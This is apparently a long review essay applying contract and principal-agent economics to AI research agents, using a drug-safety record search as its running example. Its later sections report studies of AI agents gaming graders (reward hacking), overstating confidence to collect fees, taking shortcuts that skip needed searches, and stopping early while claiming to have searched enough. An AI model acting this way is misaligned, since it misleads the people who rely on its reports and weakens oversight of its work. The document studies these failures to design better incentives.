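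The least realistic assumption is that payment can depend on the truth. Whitmeyer and Zhang say that if the agent is the principal's only source of information, "the situation is hopeless". Employers often tie pay to their own later decision instead. Baseball scouts get a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and headhunters get a share of the salary if the firm hires their candidate. Under such contracts, the principal may be unable to induce some kinds of investigation, may pay the agent more rent, and may distort her own decision. The drug team has a similar difficulty, because it could learn whether a null report was right only by having somebody search the files properly.

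### Paying for accurate probabilities

An agent that earns the same $25 for any correct report will answer "none found" after an empty search of either kind, because in both cases there is probably no record. The team then can't tell whether the risk that a record exists is 6% or 32%. It could instead ask for a probability and pay by a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the stated probability and the actual outcome. A scoring rule is proper if the agent expects to earn the most by stating the probability it believes.

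The best-known proper rule is quadratic. If the agent states a probability *r* that a record exists, it receives

$$S\,\bigl[1-(r-o)^2\bigr]$$

where *o* is 1 if the record exists and 0 if it does not, and *S* is the largest possible payment. An agent that believes the probability is *b* expects to earn the most by stating *r* = *b*, and its expected pay is then *S*[1 − *b*(1 − *b*)]. The term *b*(1 − *b*) is largest at 50% and zero at certainty, so the rule rewards an agent for becoming surer, provided that it does so for good reason.

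In the drug case, *b*(1 − *b*) averages 0.0375 after a thorough search and 0.191 after a cursory one. Thoroughness is therefore worth about 0.153*S* to the agent, so *S* must be about $39 to cover the $6. Expected pay is high, about $38, because the rule pays nearly the full amount for every honest, well-informed null report. In return, the team can tell from the reported probability how thoroughly the agent searched. An agent that searched cursorily and found nothing maximizes its expected pay by reporting 32%, and would expect to earn less if it reported 6% to look diligent. The contracts in *Buying Opinions* are also scoring rules, with stakes chosen to induce a particular investigation as cheaply as possible.

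Scoring rules work less well when the report affects the outcome that the agent's pay depends on. In *Contracting for Research*, Häfner and Taylor (2018) study a principal who decides how much to invest in a project after hearing an agent's research. She gives the agent money for an experiment, but the agent could secretly keep the money. Only the agent sees the experiment's result, which consists of a positive or negative finding and a level of significance, meaning how strongly the experiment supports the finding. The principal never learns for certain whether the project was good, because she sees only whether it succeeded and good projects sometimes fail.

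To make the agent run the experiment, she must reward positive findings when the project succeeds and negative ones when it fails. But this gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. If it overstates a positive finding, she invests more, the project is more likely to succeed, and the agent is more likely to be paid. Overstating a negative finding also helps the agent, since she invests less and the project is more likely to fail. Häfner and Taylor's remedy is a fixed fee that shrinks as the claimed significance rises, so the agent gives up guaranteed money by exaggerating. The fee gives the agent rent beyond what it earns for diligence.

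The principal can reduce the fee by treating all findings above some level of significance alike. If she ignores the difference between 97% and 99% significance, for example, her investment is only slightly off in those cases. But the agent is then less tempted to exaggerate any finding below that level, so she can pay less for each of them. The best contract therefore commits her to ignore some of the information she has paid for. Even then, the agent is only indifferent between telling the truth and exaggerating.

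### When the truth never comes out

Sometimes the principal can see a test's result but doesn't learn in time, if ever, whether it was right. Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, give the example of a home inspector. A roof may leak only in a rare storm years after the sale, so the buyer cannot make the fee depend on whether the roof leaks. The buyer can see the test results, so the inspector can't lie about them, but he can do the tests carelessly. The fee can depend only on the results and on whether the buyer goes ahead with the purchase, and it cannot be negative.

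Suppose that a careful inspection gives the right verdict 90% of the time, a careless one is no better than a coin toss, and care costs the inspector $60. If 80% of houses are sound, a careful inspector says "sound" 74% of the time and a careless one 50%. The buyer can induce care by paying $250 ($60/0.24) for a verdict of "sound". If 55% are sound, the careful inspector says "sound" only 54% of the time, so the payment must be $1,500. If exactly half are sound, both inspectors say "sound" half the time. The verdict then carries no information about care, so no payment based on it can induce care.

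In general, Chade and Kovrijnykh let effort raise the chance of a favorable result by an amount proportional to *β*<sub>h</sub> when the option is good, and lower it by an amount proportional to *β*<sub>ℓ</sub> when it is bad. The two effects cancel when the prior that the option is good equals

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\beta_\ell}{\beta_\ell+\beta_h}$$

Around this prior, inducing effort is so expensive that the principal does without it, even though the information may be very valuable to her. Information is most valuable at the prior where she would be undecided without it, and that prior can be close to this one.

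Below that prior, the agent should earn more for bad news. If only 20% of houses are sound, a careful inspector finds defects 74% of the time and a careless one 50%. The buyer should therefore pay for "defective", even though she would rather hear "sound", because "defective" is better evidence of care. This holds only if the inspector cannot misreport, since a bonus for bad news would otherwise lead inspectors to invent defects.

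Chade and Kovrijnykh find that if the buyer has houses inspected one after another, she should pay the inspector nothing until she buys. Each result then raises or lowers the final payment the inspector can expect. For some values, she should even commit to sometimes passing up a house the inspector has approved, although buying it would be profitable.

The drug team never faces such a prior when it pays for verified finds. A record can be found only if it exists, so more effort always makes a verified find more likely. But if the team paid for unchecked warnings, and cursory reading of files without a record produced a false alarm 40% of the time, thorough and cursory agents would both raise a warning in 36% of searches. No bonus for warnings could then give an agent a reason to be thorough.

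### Paying for progress

On a long project, the principal may want to pay for signs of progress as well as for the final result. Li (2026) concludes in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* that she gains nothing from this when only the agent can see the signs. His example is a scientist working on a drug that may or may not be viable. Success is public, but before it happens the scientist may privately see a result that proves the drug viable. The scientist can hide such a result or claim one that never happened.

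In Li's numerical example, the project has a 75% chance of being good. Each period of work costs the agent 1 and has a 50% chance of success if the project is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. In a good project, each period also has a 10% chance of producing the private finding. If the principal could see findings, she would offer a bonus of 3.68 for success in any of the first three periods and cut it to 2 once a finding appeared. By then the agent knows the project is good and has a 50% chance of success each period, so a bonus of 2 covers the cost of working.

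When findings are private, the agent would hide a finding to keep the higher bonus. The best contract therefore ignores reports. It pays a bonus of 3.57, 3.61 or 3.68 for success in the first, second or third period, and 2 for success in any later period. After three periods without success or a finding, the agent puts the chance of success at about 21%. A bonus of 2 then has an expected value of only 0.42, so the agent quits, while an agent who has made a finding carries on.

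The bonus rises over the first three periods because the agent has an additional reason to work early on. An early finding would assure it that the project is good while high bonuses are still available. This incentive weakens as those periods run out, so the bonus has to rise to compensate.

Li shows that the same contract remains best if the agent can hide findings but not fake them, so hard evidence of progress doesn't save the principal money. This result requires that a finding settle whether the project is good. When findings are nearly but not fully conclusive, Li shows that a fixed schedule is nearly the best. He notes that the US National Institutes of Health uses annual progress reports to decide whether a grant continues, but generally sets the yearly amounts in advance.

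The drug team can still pay its agent for a verified find, because the record is what the team wants and so corresponds to success in Li's model. By the same reasoning, the team should not pay extra for a report halfway through that the search is going well.

### Accepting or rejecting without paying

In a separate line of research, the principal pays nothing and can only accept or reject what the agent proposes. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) considers an agent that examines a fixed number of options, *n*, and proposes one. Each option has one value for the principal and another for the agent. The principal sees only the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing.

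She can protect herself with a simple rule, announced in advance, that she will accept any option worth at least some threshold to her. If she sets the threshold at the median value of the best of the *n* options, she gets on average at least half of what she would get by examining the same options and choosing for herself. This holds however different the agent's preferences are. (When several options can have exactly the threshold value, she may have to insist on more than the threshold.)

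The proof uses a result about gamblers who must accept or decline a series of prizes as they appear. An agent with any acceptable option will propose one, since a rejection gives it nothing. The best option reaches the threshold half the time, so the principal gets the threshold value at least half the time, plus whatever the proposal is worth above it. When an option clears the threshold, there is at least a 50% chance that no other does, and the agent must then propose that option, whatever it would prefer. On average, she therefore gets at least half the sum of the threshold and the options' total excess over it. The best option cannot be worth more than that sum, so she gets at least half its value on average.

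If the two sides' values are independent and vary smoothly, a different threshold guarantees 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. If she can also see what the proposal is worth to the agent, she can demand more when the agent gains more, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of options grows.

These guarantees hold even in the worst case, but their thresholds can be poor choices in a particular case. Suppose the drug team wants a substitute for drug B and the agent assesses ten candidates. Each candidate's value to the team is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the agent's preference. The best of the ten is worth 0.91 on average. The median rule sets the threshold at 0.93 and yields 0.48 on average, slightly less than the 0.50 the team would get by accepting anything. A threshold of about 0.72 yields 0.83. A team that knows roughly how good the candidates are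 should therefore calculate its own threshold.

The guarantee can fail if the agent must propose or discard each option before seeing the next, as with job candidates or investments that soon expire. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) shows that the principal's share can then fall to the order of 1/*n*, because the agent passes up options that are good for her while it waits for one that is much better for itself.

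Their small example has two rounds, with one option in each. The first option is always worth 3 to the agent, and is worth 8 to the principal a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The second is always worth 4 to the principal, and is worth 16 to the agent a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. If the principal searched herself, she would take the 8 if it appeared and otherwise wait for the 4, averaging 5. If she is willing to accept the option worth 16 to the agent, the agent always waits for the second round, and she gets at most 4. Her best rule is to refuse that option, even though it is also worth 4 to her, and to refuse the first option when it is worth only 1 to her. She then averages 4.25.

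The worst cases require enormous differences in how much the agent values the options, and Braun and colleagues prove better guarantees when those differences are limited. They also find that letting the agent look a few options ahead helps. Records in a hospital's files do not expire, so an agent searching them can go back to an earlier one, and the original guarantee is the relevant one.

A greater obstacle for the drug team is that the threshold depends on *n*, the number of options the agent examined. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing *n* matters more to the principal than knowing what the agent gains from its proposal. If the agent assesses three substitutes instead of ten, a threshold of 0.93 yields only 0.18, though the best of three is worth 0.75 on average. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also study an agent that must spend resources to check whether each option on a known list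 is feasible, and find a rule that again guarantees half. But they leave open the case closest to a research agent's, in which the agent spends resources on each new candidate and decides for itself when to stop.

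## Why an AI agent might search too little or overstate its work

A language model has no use for money and never gets tired, so unlike the agents in economic models, it may seem to have no reason to shirk. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, but that developers can ostensibly design an AI agent's rewards to prevent shirking. Nobody would then need to monitor the agent or enforce a contract with it.

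Hadfield and Koh also explain why developers may fail at this. A developer can't write a reward that covers everything she wants from a model, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers every eventuality. So the developer can't be sure what the trained model optimizes. In some experiments, language models choose as if they were maximizing something consistent, but other researchers dispute that their preferences are stable.

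The incentive constraint applies whether or not the agent gets tired. An AI agent's penalty for effort and its reward can come from its training, the settings it runs under, or the finances of the company that runs it.

### Penalties and rewards in training

According to *LightSearcher* (2025), models trained to search tend to search too much if they are rewarded only for accuracy, so developers add a penalty for tool use. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning as a primary way to make models use tools sparingly. The aim is to remove redundant calls without losing correct answers. Shorter runs save developers and providers money, and users get their answers sooner.

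A penalty can also remove searches worth making. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about images, tested an earlier system's rule, which multiplies the reward by 0.9 if the agent makes any tool call. Suppose a developer applied this rule to searches like the drug-safety team's and gave one point for a correct report. If 4% of files hold a record of an interaction, an agent that answers "none found" without opening anything is right 96% of the time and averages 0.96 points. A thorough search is right 99.6% of the time but averages 0.90 after the penalty, so training would favor not searching. If 40% of files hold a record, not searching averages 0.60 and a thorough search 0.86. The penalty therefore does the most harm where records are rare, which is also where most reports are null.

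The experiments in *ProMMSearchAgent* suggest that the penalty can make an agent "tool-shy", so that it searches too little on questions that need outside knowledge. When the agent instead earned one point for any tool call, it searched on nearly 100% of questions, whether or not it needed to. A reward that depended on whether a search was necessary worked better. With it, the agent used a tool on fewer questions in an easier test (74.7%, down from 80.5%) and on more in a harder one (94.0%, up from 71.4%). The timing of a penalty may matter too, as *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can discourage a model from trying its tools, so that it keeps avoiding them and never learns when they help.

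Other developers have tried to reward the right amount of search. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a correct answer 0.9 points and adds 0.5% of that for each tool call, up to 30 calls. A wrong answer gets no bonus, however many calls the agent makes. But the agent can still raise its reward by making pointless calls after it has found the correct answer. *SearchArt* (2026) rewards runs whose length falls within a middle range, because its agents did badly both when they stopped too early and when they kept searching without making progress.

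*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses tasks whose necessary calls are known and penalizes an agent only when it exceeds the necessary number by more than half, so a task that needs four calls allows six. This works when the developer built the task, but nobody has a list of the necessary calls for a real search of 10,000 hospital records. *LightSearcher* avoids the need for a list by recording the fewest calls with which the model has answered a question well and penalizing later attempts that use more, though this means one lucky short search could set the limit for all later attempts.

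These experiments are good evidence that a small change in the reward can raise or lower the amount of searching.

### Effort moves to what the grader measures

Even without a penalty on searching, training can favor work that a grader detects over work it misses. Economists call this the multi-task problem, from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If an employer pays for one part of a job and can't measure another, workers shift their effort to the paid part. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents.

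In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work. The principal gives quality *i* a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and the evaluation gives it a weight *r*<sub>i</sub> if it measures that quality at all. The agent acts as if the weights were

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not}$$

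where *λ* is the extent to which the evaluation, and not the principal's interest, governs the agent's behavior. Unless *λ* is zero, the qualities that nobody measures get too little effort.

For example, a principal might care equally about how thoroughly an agent searched and how well its report is organized and cited, while the grader can see only the organization and citations. If each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent should spend half its effort on each. But if the grader gives the visible quality the same weight as the principal does, the agent spends 80% of its effort on presentation and 20% on searching when *λ* is 0.5. When *λ* is 0.8, searching gets only 4%. The total effort is the same in each case, so a token count wouldn't reveal the change.

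The distortion is smaller if the hidden quality affects a visible one. A thorough search usually makes an answer more accurate, so a grader that checks accuracy also rewards thoroughness indirectly. But this effect is weak when there is rarely anything to find, because a careless search that finds nothing is then usually right too.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and in any pair the agent may misuse one tool's output as input to the other. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities they can measure falls toward zero. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a constant fraction of tool pairs adds a new quality to evaluate.

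The theory also assumes that an agent divides its effort as though it were maximizing a fixed weighted sum. Wang and Huang leave testing this to future experiments that would vary a model's budget, tools and reward weights and compare its behavior with the predictions. Their prediction that a model with more tools will do worse on unmeasured qualities is also untested.

### Who chooses the setting and who pays

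After training, the effort setting and token budget still limit how much work an agent does. The person who chooses them is often not the person who relies on the report. A company that builds a research product on somebody else's model pays for every token, so it can save money by choosing a lower effort setting, but its customers suffer the consequences if the agent misses a record.

A change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how hard it can be to detect such a decision. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users then complained about quality, and Anthropic traced the complaints to this change and two others, none of which altered the underlying model. It had resolved all three by April 20. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, describes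 one of the others as a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's record of its own reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on.

Claude Code users could raise the effort setting themselves. But Pro subscribers using Cowork, another Anthropic product, or the desktop version of Claude could not, according to Fortune (2026). Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, denied that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model and disputed complaints about a lack of transparency. He said the company would test a high default for business customers, even though it would use more tokens and take longer. The episode is evidence that a provider can reduce effort without its customers being able to identify the cause, but not that Anthropic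 did so to save money.

### What each way of charging encourages

Whether a provider gains from less searching depends on how it charges. Suppose a full search with a strong model uses a million tokens, costs the provider $6 and gives a correct result 90% of the time. A search half as long costs $3 and is right 70% of the time, and one twice as long costs $12 and is right 95% of the time. A full search with a cheaper model also uses a million tokens, but costs $1 and is right only 40% of the time. The following table gives the provider's average profit under three ways of charging.

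| What the provider runs | Flat fee of $10 | $10 per million tokens | $16 per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, strong model | $4.00 | $4.00 | $8.40 |
| Half the search, strong model | $7.00 | $2.00 | $8.20 |
| Twice the search, strong model | −$2.00 | $8.00 | $3.20 |
| Full-length search, cheaper model billed as the strong one | $9.00 | $9.00 | $5.40 |

Under a flat fee, the provider has a reason to do too little work, because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The same is true of a monthly subscription if the customer stays within its usage limits. Under a price per token, the provider instead has a reason to pad the work, even with useless searches, since the customer pays for failed queries too. With either way of charging, the provider can profit by secretly using a cheaper model. Under a price per token, it could also make the cheaper model do twice the work and earn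 $18.

Payment by result makes the full search the most profitable only if the payment is large enough. At $12 per correct result, the provider would earn $5.40 from half the search and $4.80 from the full search. The full search earns as much as half the search only once the payment reaches $15. At $16, the customer pays $14.40 on average, compared with $10 under the other two arrangements. She must also be able to recognize a correct result, which she usually can't do with a null report. If she pays for any report she finds acceptable, the provider gains by making reports look thorough.

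Customers billed per token may also be unable to check the count. Software can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way, and the provider reports how many it used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can exploit this to overcharge substantially without arousing suspicion, even if it must disclose how the model generates text. The paper proposes charging by the character, since the number of characters doesn't depend on how the text is divided. That would stop false token counts, but a longer text would still cost more. Customers also can't count the characters in reasoning that the provider doesn't show them.

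Most of this is reasoning about what providers could gain, without evidence of what they actually do. The table also leaves out the risk that a provider that cheats will lose customers.

### Choosing a model as well as an effort level

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out how large a share of the value of its work an agent must receive before it uses a better model. The agent secretly chooses a model and a number of tokens, *x*. The principal sees only the quality of the result, measured as the percentage of questions answered correctly:

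$$q(x) = M\,(1-e^{-kx})$$

This is the search curve from the submarine patrols with a ceiling, *M*, that depends on the model. The constant *k* measures how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. If the agent receives a share *α* of the value and pays *c* per token, the number of tokens that suits it best is

$$x^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{c}{Mk}$$

The agent does nothing if its share is below *τ*. As the share rises above that, the agent spends more tokens, but each increase has less effect than the last. If the better model needs a larger share before it is worth using, the agent starts with the cheaper one and may switch abruptly to the better one at some higher share. A flat payment on top of the share doesn't change how many tokens the agent spends or which model it uses.

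Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to small, freely available models answering competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They allowed for the tokens that a model uses before it gets anything right. One pair of models was Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The fitted values imply that an agent with a share just under 37% uses the smaller model, spends about 700 tokens and gets 47% of the answers right. Just above 37%, it uses the larger model, spends about 590 tokens and gets 70% right. Anyone who judged effort by token count would therefore think the agent had begun to slack, even though the principal was getting much better work.

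The principal does better by offering the larger share, 37%, which leaves her about 45 points of value per question on a scale of 100. If she settled for the smaller model, her best offer would be a share of about 14%, which would leave her 37 points. A fixed cost of checking each answer wouldn't change the best share, but if it exceeded those 45 points, she would do better not to delegate.

Sreenivas and Larson tested whether an agent could find the best choices without knowing the curves. They used a bandit algorithm, which tries options repeatedly and comes to favor those that have given the highest rewards. It ran for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions, with a randomly chosen share in each round. The table compares the predicted thresholds with those the algorithm learned.

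| Cheaper model | Dearer model | Predicted threshold | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | DeepSeek R1 7B | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | 25.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 4 E4B | 41.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DeepSeek R1 1.5B | Above 100% | Always the cheaper model |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | Gemma 4 E4B | None | Always the dearer model |

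Eight pairings on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, gave similarly close results. A second bandit algorithm, acting as the principal opposite the trained agent, settled on shares close to those predicted to be best.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Sreenivas and Larson set the prices of the more expensive models themselves, usually so that a threshold would exist. They also gave the algorithm a reward equal to the agent's profit. The simulations therefore show that a program built to maximize this profit can learn to do so, but they don't test whether a deployed research agent behaves as if it kept the money it saved.

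In a small additional test, three larger language models received a description of the prices and the profit goal and made their own choices. All three moved toward the better model as the share rose, but they bought fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. This under-search came from poor judgment and would have reduced the agent's own profit. The economic model also assumes that the principal can see the quality of each result, which is easy for mathematics problems with known answers and much harder for a literature review.

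### When the search helps another agent

In a large research system, one agent may do the searching while another agent's report benefits. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) models this situation as a text game. Two agents must each choose an option in their own case. One option in each case is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that other agent must pay for a query and give up the chance to answer an easy question of its own. It can then post a warning before both agents choose.

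An agent earns 0.35 points for answering its own question and 0.15 for choosing the right option. Each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly, and a query normally deducts 0.10. If both agents query and pass on what they learn, each earns 0.65 minus the deduction for the query. If both answer their own questions, each earns 0.35. Both therefore score higher by cooperating as long as a query deducts less than 0.30.

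OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this pattern, querying 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 also queried less as the cost rose, from 100% of the time when queries were free to 13% at a cost of 0.40. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, queried 56% of the time when queries were free and only 6% at a cost of 0.15, though cooperation would still have been worthwhile. These figures come from three sets of 15 games at each cost.

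A second experiment isolated the private incentive. Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always led to team success, and varied the share of the team's reward that went to the agent. At a query cost of 0.10, an agent that maximizes only its own points should query if its share exceeds 45%. Across nine query costs, Sol never queried just below the predicted share and always queried just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra, from Nvidia, switched almost as sharply. Opus also switched near the predicted share, but queried in 46% of all cases where a query would cost it more than it gained. Fable queried in 98% of those cases.

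Opus and Fable understood the payoffs perfectly when asked about them. In explaining their choices, they sometimes acknowledged their own loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice. So models differ in whether they act on an incentive they understand. Fable's behavior also differed sharply between the two experiments. A principal shouldn't assume that an agent is selfish, or that an agent that was generous in one setting will be generous in another.

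Malenfant then trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, to imitate scripted examples of good play, which raised its team success from 1% to 65%. An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to query about 75% of the time but rarely passed on the information, and its team success stayed below 1%.

In a method called GEPA, a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions after seeing its scores. GEPA raised the team success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, while Muse's query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. Malenfant had designed the game so that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. Muse's new instructions were to avoid that option, which made queries unnecessary. When Malenfant removed this pattern, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89% of the time when the pattern was removed and 100% of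 the time when it was reversed.

A research agent could learn a similar shortcut if most of its training searches had nothing to find. It could score well by answering "none found" without searching, and the fault would appear only when the files did contain a record.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options. It gives credit for a query only if querying improves the result in every game of a set. With instructions produced this way, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time, even after the regularity disappeared. Another model, OLMo-7B, queried 99% of the time in the original game but succeeded in only 42% of games, because it still made mistakes when passing on and using the information.

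In all these experiments, the model lost a number of points for each query, as stated in its instructions. A model that responds to a stated penalty may respond differently to the computing it actually uses, which may never appear in its instructions.

### Why honest confidence breaks down

An agent can also mislead by overstating its confidence in its work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who can do each task herself at some cost or pay an agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents always report honestly, while others report whatever earns the most fees, and the user doesn't know which kind she has.

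In the last period, an agent has no future work to gain from a good reputation. If the user delegates only after a report of high confidence, a strategic agent will report high confidence on every task. Agents can't all be honest in the earlier period either. If they were, the user would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck, so a strategic agent would overstate its confidence because doing so wouldn't hurt its reputation.

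The user may still benefit from delegating. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to her, doing it herself costs $6 and the agent charges $2. She should delegate if the chance of success is above 60%. Suppose also that 40% of tasks are easy, and that the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If half of all agents are strategic, agents report high confidence on 70% of tasks (the 40% that are easy and half of the 60% that are hard). The chance of success after such a report is 64%, so she delegates. If more than two thirds of agents are strategic, the chance falls below 60% and she does every task herself.

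If another period follows, how much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. An agent that would keep the user's trust even after a failure bluffs on every hard task. If a single failure would end her trust, the agent weighs the present fee against the next one. In the example, a bluff fails 70% of the time, so the agent always bluffs if it values the present fee at more than 70% of the next one. Otherwise it bluffs only some of the time. The more the user trusts such an agent, the more it can bluff, because she is more willing to excuse a failure.

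Arghal and colleagues had a language model play the agent and told it the true chance that it would succeed. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. In cases where the theory predicts that an agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how secure its own reputation was, and these mistakes made it more honest than the theory predicts.

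The model then answered real mathematics questions and judged its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. The game widened this gap from about 10 percentage points to 19. It also made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

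By their calculation, a trusting user loses 68% of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent when the agent bluffs as it did in the first test. Most of that loss remains even for a user who knows exactly how often the agent bluffs, because she can discount a confident report but still can't tell which tasks were hard.

The experiment gave the model a reason to seek fees. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human approval could give deployed agents a similar aim, but they didn't test this. The theory also assumes that the user updates her beliefs perfectly and that the agent knows its own chance of success. In the mathematics test, however, the model was overconfident before the game began.

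Reputation would restrain a search agent even less than it does in this model, where the user learns whether each delegated task succeeded. The drug-safety team may never learn that a null report was wrong. If the team discovers only one in ten missed records, overstating a search would damage the agent's reputation a tenth as often as it would if the team discovered them all.

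## How soon AI research agents stop searching

To find out whether agents actually stop early, researchers can give an agent a generous budget, let it decide when it has finished, and look at what it left undone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with two real research projects, in tests they call shadow evaluations.

### Two projects with money left over

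Each test used the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. An agent worked on the question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the result as if it were a conference submission. The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to detect when TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data, have become inaccurate because the data have changed.

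Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at an extra-high reasoning setting. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for processors to run experiments, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, and the researchers encouraged them to use what was left. Neither spent half of the $3,000. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that the agent on the personality project spent $1,130 (38%) and the one on the TabPFN project spent $1,235 (41%).

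The agents also settled on a direction early. Agents in trial runs had committed too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues told these agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a critic agent judged that they had explored enough. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours testing three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing agent again recommended rejection.

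The human graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale of 1 to 6. One of the TabPFN paper's main claims was in effect a null report. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". He knew from his own work that the signals it tried don't work, so those results were probably right, but they are weak evidence about the signals it didn't try.

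The graders objected mostly to the choice of data and the reasoning, so the unspent money may not have been the main problem. Kirgis and colleagues also doubt that even several more weeks would have produced a positive result. They suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in a given time. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it learned about research from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

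GPT-5.6 Sol then worked on the TabPFN question, using software that restarted it whenever it stopped with budget left. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went on trying out ideas before it tested one at a larger scale. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small, and its paper contributed nothing new.

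These are only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth reporting. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they designed the tests and interpreted the results. They plan to repeat the tests with more papers and newer models.

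Some agents spend their whole budget. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), an experiment with 16 research agents, the spending limit constrained 12 of them.

### Stopping too early

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tests agents on 100 research tasks and reports an extreme case of stopping early. One run of the model qwen3.7-max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote down a hypothesis and what would disprove it, then announced that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no code and run no experiment. It may have wrongly treated the task as a conversation in which somebody would reply.

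*CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in simulated stores designed to steer them toward worse products. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times at a high effort setting. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best available. The count covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often the agent stops on the first page overall. Successful and unsuccessful agents both frequently stated that they had searched enough, so such a statement is a poor guide to whether they had.

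For simpler questions, researchers can check whether an agent had the evidence it needed when it stopped. *HALT* (2026) uses a separate small model to check whether the evidence covers the question. An agent with 7 billion parameters stopped without ever passing this check on 51%, 64% and 79% of questions in three datasets that require combining several facts. It ran out of budget on at most 0.5% of questions, so it could have kept searching in nearly all of these cases. Some of these stops may have been harmless, since a model can sometimes answer from what it learned in training.

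Tasks that ask for a complete list are closer to the drug-safety team's search. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 tasks in 17 fields. Many ask for every item that meets certain conditions, such as all countries with a given population, life expectancy and vaccination rate. Before it stops, an agent must judge whether there are more items it hasn't found. Gupta and colleagues saw some agents stop too early and others pad their lists with doubtful answers. But the test scores only the final list, so we can't tell from a low score whether the agent searched too little or searched badly.

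### Stopping too late

Agents also keep searching when they no longer need to. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models averaged 0.62 searches per question, although they first had the right answer after an average of 0.36. More searching also made models worse at recognizing questions that have no answer, with their accuracy at declining to answer falling from 52.3% to 46.3%.

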